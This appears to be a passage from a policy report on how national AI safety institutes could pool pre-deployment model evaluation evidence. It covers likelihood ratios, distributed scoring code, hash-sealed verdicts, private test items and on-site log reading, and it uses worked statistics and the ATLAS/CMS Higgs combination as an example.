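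In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had each run independent tests but had worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They described the o1 test in the same words (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They therefore gathered evidence separately but interpreted it partly together. In neither description of the joint work did they specify whether they had exchanged logs, scores or verdicts. In both reports they also warned readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release, so there are no separate verdicts to compare.

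Britain did not publish its biology findings for either model. The American institute did share logs, at least within its own government, by letting experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts.

The hacking tests used different tasks. The American institute used 40 public exercises, while the British one used 15 public and 32 private ones. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* shows the upgraded model slightly behind the best earlier model in the American test, with 32.5 per cent against 35. In the British test it was ahead, with 36 per cent against 29 on tasks of "apprentice" difficulty. The American gap is one exercise out of 40, so the two results hardly conflict.

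NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, says that o1 solved 36 per cent of Britain's apprentice-level tasks, compared with 46 per cent for the best earlier model. The technical report gives 46 per cent for both, so partners who read different documents would disagree about whether o1 did worse than the earlier model. Anyone with the log could count the solved tasks and find out which figure was right.

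Britain has since made agreements with other partners. A memorandum with Australia from May 2026, described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, covers research findings, information on the abilities of leading models, and possible staff exchanges. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced a similar arrangement on 13 October and said the two countries would explore coordinated tests. Sensitive reports may go through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

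The announcements do not specify whether "information" includes logs. Six of the network's ten members are outside Five Eyes. If the other four gave them the same warning, the six might not know that all four warnings came from one test, much as Western intelligence services did not know how many of them relied on Curveball.

### Stating a likelihood ratio

An institute that must withhold its log can still report how strongly its evidence points one way. In the earlier example, three institutes each ran 100 tasks and counted 9, 9 and 18 failures. Each would raise an alarm above 10, so the majority saw no problem. Suppose they had instead reported how strongly their results favoured a true failure rate of 14 per cent over one of 6 per cent. For k failures in 100 tasks, the likelihood ratio is

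(0.14/0.06)ᵏ × (0.86/0.94)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

This gives 0.63 for 9 failures and about 2,860 for 18. The runs were separate, so the ratios multiply to about 1,100 in favour of the higher rate. The institutes would have found the danger that their verdicts did not show, without sharing any tasks or answers, and each government could have applied its own prior.

But any error in the scoring carries over into the likelihood ratio. If the third institute's scorer had missed half of the 18 failures, it would also have reported 0.63. The product of the three ratios would then be about 0.25, or 4 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and nothing in the three figures would show the mistake.

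The ratio also depends on which two possibilities the institute chose to compare. A government worried about a failure rate of 20 per cent would need a different ratio. For a simple count, the institute can solve this by reporting the number of tasks and failures. For a claim such as "this model could help an amateur break into a network", it has to guess how often dangerous and harmless models would each produce the score it observed, and it should state that guess. It should also identify the logs it used, so that nobody multiplies two ratios from the same test.

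### Sending code to the logs

A partner could find the faulty scorer without reading any answers by sending its own scorer to the institute that holds the log. Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety system, works similarly. Health insurers and other organisations keep their patient records but arrange them in a common format. When the agency wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, a coordinating centre sends them all the same program. They run it on their own computers and return summary figures.

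This is more flexible than publishing a fixed set of tables, because a partner can ask a new question after the test. Institutes could use Inspect, the British testing software, as their common format.

Suppose each of the three institutes sends its scorer to the other two, and scorer C misses half of all failures. If each run contains exactly the expected 14 failures, the results would be:

| | Log A | Log B | Log C |
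|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Scorer B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Scorer C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The low row suggests that the scorer is the cause of the low counts. A clumsy prompt at institute C would produce a low column, because every scorer would find few failures in log C. A low row is also clearer evidence than a low column, which could be due to chance in one test run. All three scorers judged the same 300 answers, so chance in the test runs cannot explain why one found half as many failures.

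Institutes would lose this advantage if they all ran the same program, as in Sentinel, because a mistake in it would affect every result. Each institute should therefore write its own. Even then, a program counts only what its author thought to look for. In the 2025 hacking exercise, such a program would have recorded the failed attempts but not the wrong file name that caused some of them.

The institute that holds the logs also decides which ones the program reads. It has to inspect the program and its output, because a badly or dishonestly designed program could copy out the answers it was meant to count. If the scorer is an AI model on another company's servers, the answers still leave the institute. According to Edwards, the American centre has been working since March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

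### Recording verdicts before opening logs

Two institutes that can exchange logs can keep their first verdicts independent by reaching them before the exchange. Each runs its test, records its settings, score and verdict, and seals the document. They then open each other's logs, look for faults and write a second verdict. If they publish both the first and second verdicts, readers can see what the exchange changed.

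The seal can be a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text. An institute can therefore publish the code on Monday, keep the verdict secret, and prove on Friday that it has not altered a word. (A one-word verdict needs some random text added, or a partner could try "safe" and "unsafe" and see which matched.)

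The network already regards preregistration as best practice. For NAAIMES, this includes a reviewed draft of the report, written before testers start setting up the model. An institute would only need to add the sealed verdict.

Particle physicists offer a large-scale example of separate analysis followed by combination. At CERN, near Geneva, the ATLAS and CMS teams built different detectors, recorded different collisions and analysed them separately to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. Each team used two methods, one based on decays into two photons and one on decays into four leptons (electrons or muons). In 2015 they published a joint measurement. The figures are in gigaelectronvolts, the physicists' unit for such masses:

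| | Two photons | Four leptons |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 126.02 ± 0.51 | 124.51 ± 0.52 |
| CMS | 124.70 ± 0.34 | 125.59 ± 0.45 |
| Both teams | 125.07 ± 0.29 | 125.15 ± 0.40 |

ATLAS's photon figure was 1.5 higher than its lepton figure, a gap of about two standard errors. A physicist with only those results might have suspected a fault in one of the methods. But CMS's gap went the other way, which made chance a more likely explanation, and the combined figures for the two methods almost agree. If the teams had adjusted their analyses to match before publishing, they would have lost this check.

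The teams got a joint result of 125.09 ± 0.24 by combining their final mass data and statistical models, including the possible sources of error. They did not need the raw detector records. A simple weighted average of the four separate figures gives 125.11, so the summaries alone would have been nearly enough in this case.

The teams were not fully separated, because each could read the other's earlier published estimates. The physicists had also calibrated their two detectors against well-known particles. Institutes lack such known cases, so similar scores from two institutes are less reassuring.

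Sealing also does not stop staff from talking beforehand. Two institutes that meet every week, or hear about each other's findings from the developer, may seal verdicts that are already alike. An institute could also seal several verdicts and later reveal only the one that suited it, unless its partners allowed only one per test.

A member without access to the model can still use part of the method. Its partner can send the model's answers first and withhold the scores until the member has scored the answers itself. Singapore did something similar in the agent exercise when it kept the AI judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

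### Sharing some test items and keeping others

Institutes can also divide their tests into a common part and a private part. If two institutes run the same 50 tasks on the same model and get very different scores, their prompts, settings or scorers are the likely cause. Each institute then runs another 50 tasks that its partners have not seen. The private scores are more independent, because an oddity in the common tasks cannot affect them.

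Private tasks also protect against leaks into training data. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests comparing a model's score on published questions with its score on the withheld ones. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of 50 published tasks and 40 per cent of 50 private tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.098,

so the gap is about two standard errors. If the institute divided the tasks at random, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 4 per cent of the time, and the model has probably seen some of the published tasks. If the institute wrote the private tasks separately, they may just be harder.

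The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. NIST went further in July 2026 and launched a programme that tests models only on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme began with models that process images as well as text, in areas such as genomics and quantum science. Test questions are harder to keep secret when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the questions have to pass through those servers.

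NAAIMES suggests that, as a starting point, evaluators use 70 to 80 per cent of their items to improve their prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score. Under this arrangement, institutes could share the larger set and keep the smaller one private. But an institute with 100 hacking exercises might then have only 25 for its final score, which would double the standard error in the first section's example from 3.8 to 7.6 points.

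Partners also cannot check the private part, so they would not notice a wrong answer key or a missing file. If two institutes exchanged their private tasks after retiring them, they could find such faults and correct the record, though only after the original verdict.

### Reading logs where they are kept

An owner who will not release a log may let visitors read it on the premises, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. This keeps the dangerous answers and the company's secrets on site, and it lets visitors look for unexpected faults, which they could not do with a likelihood ratio or a table of counts.

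Institutes could let each other's visiting staff read logs on site. The British agreements with Australia and Canada both mention staff exchanges, so a Canadian analyst working in London might read a log that Britain could not send to Ottawa. The analyst would still need permission to share a conclusion with the Canadian institute, and Britain might have to ask the developer before giving it.

The institutes could limit the host's control by agreeing what visitors may see and publish before a test, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing. They could also let the visitors draw a random sample from a complete list of runs. If a fault affects 5 per cent of the transcripts, visitors who always recognise it need to read 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example. If it affects 2 per cent, they need to read 149. Long agent transcripts would make reading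 that many difficult in a short visit.

Visitors also tend to hear the host's explanation before they form their own. They can protect their independence by reading the sample and recording a verdict before they interview the staff. But they can't rerun a task that looks suspicious unless the host also gives them access to the model.
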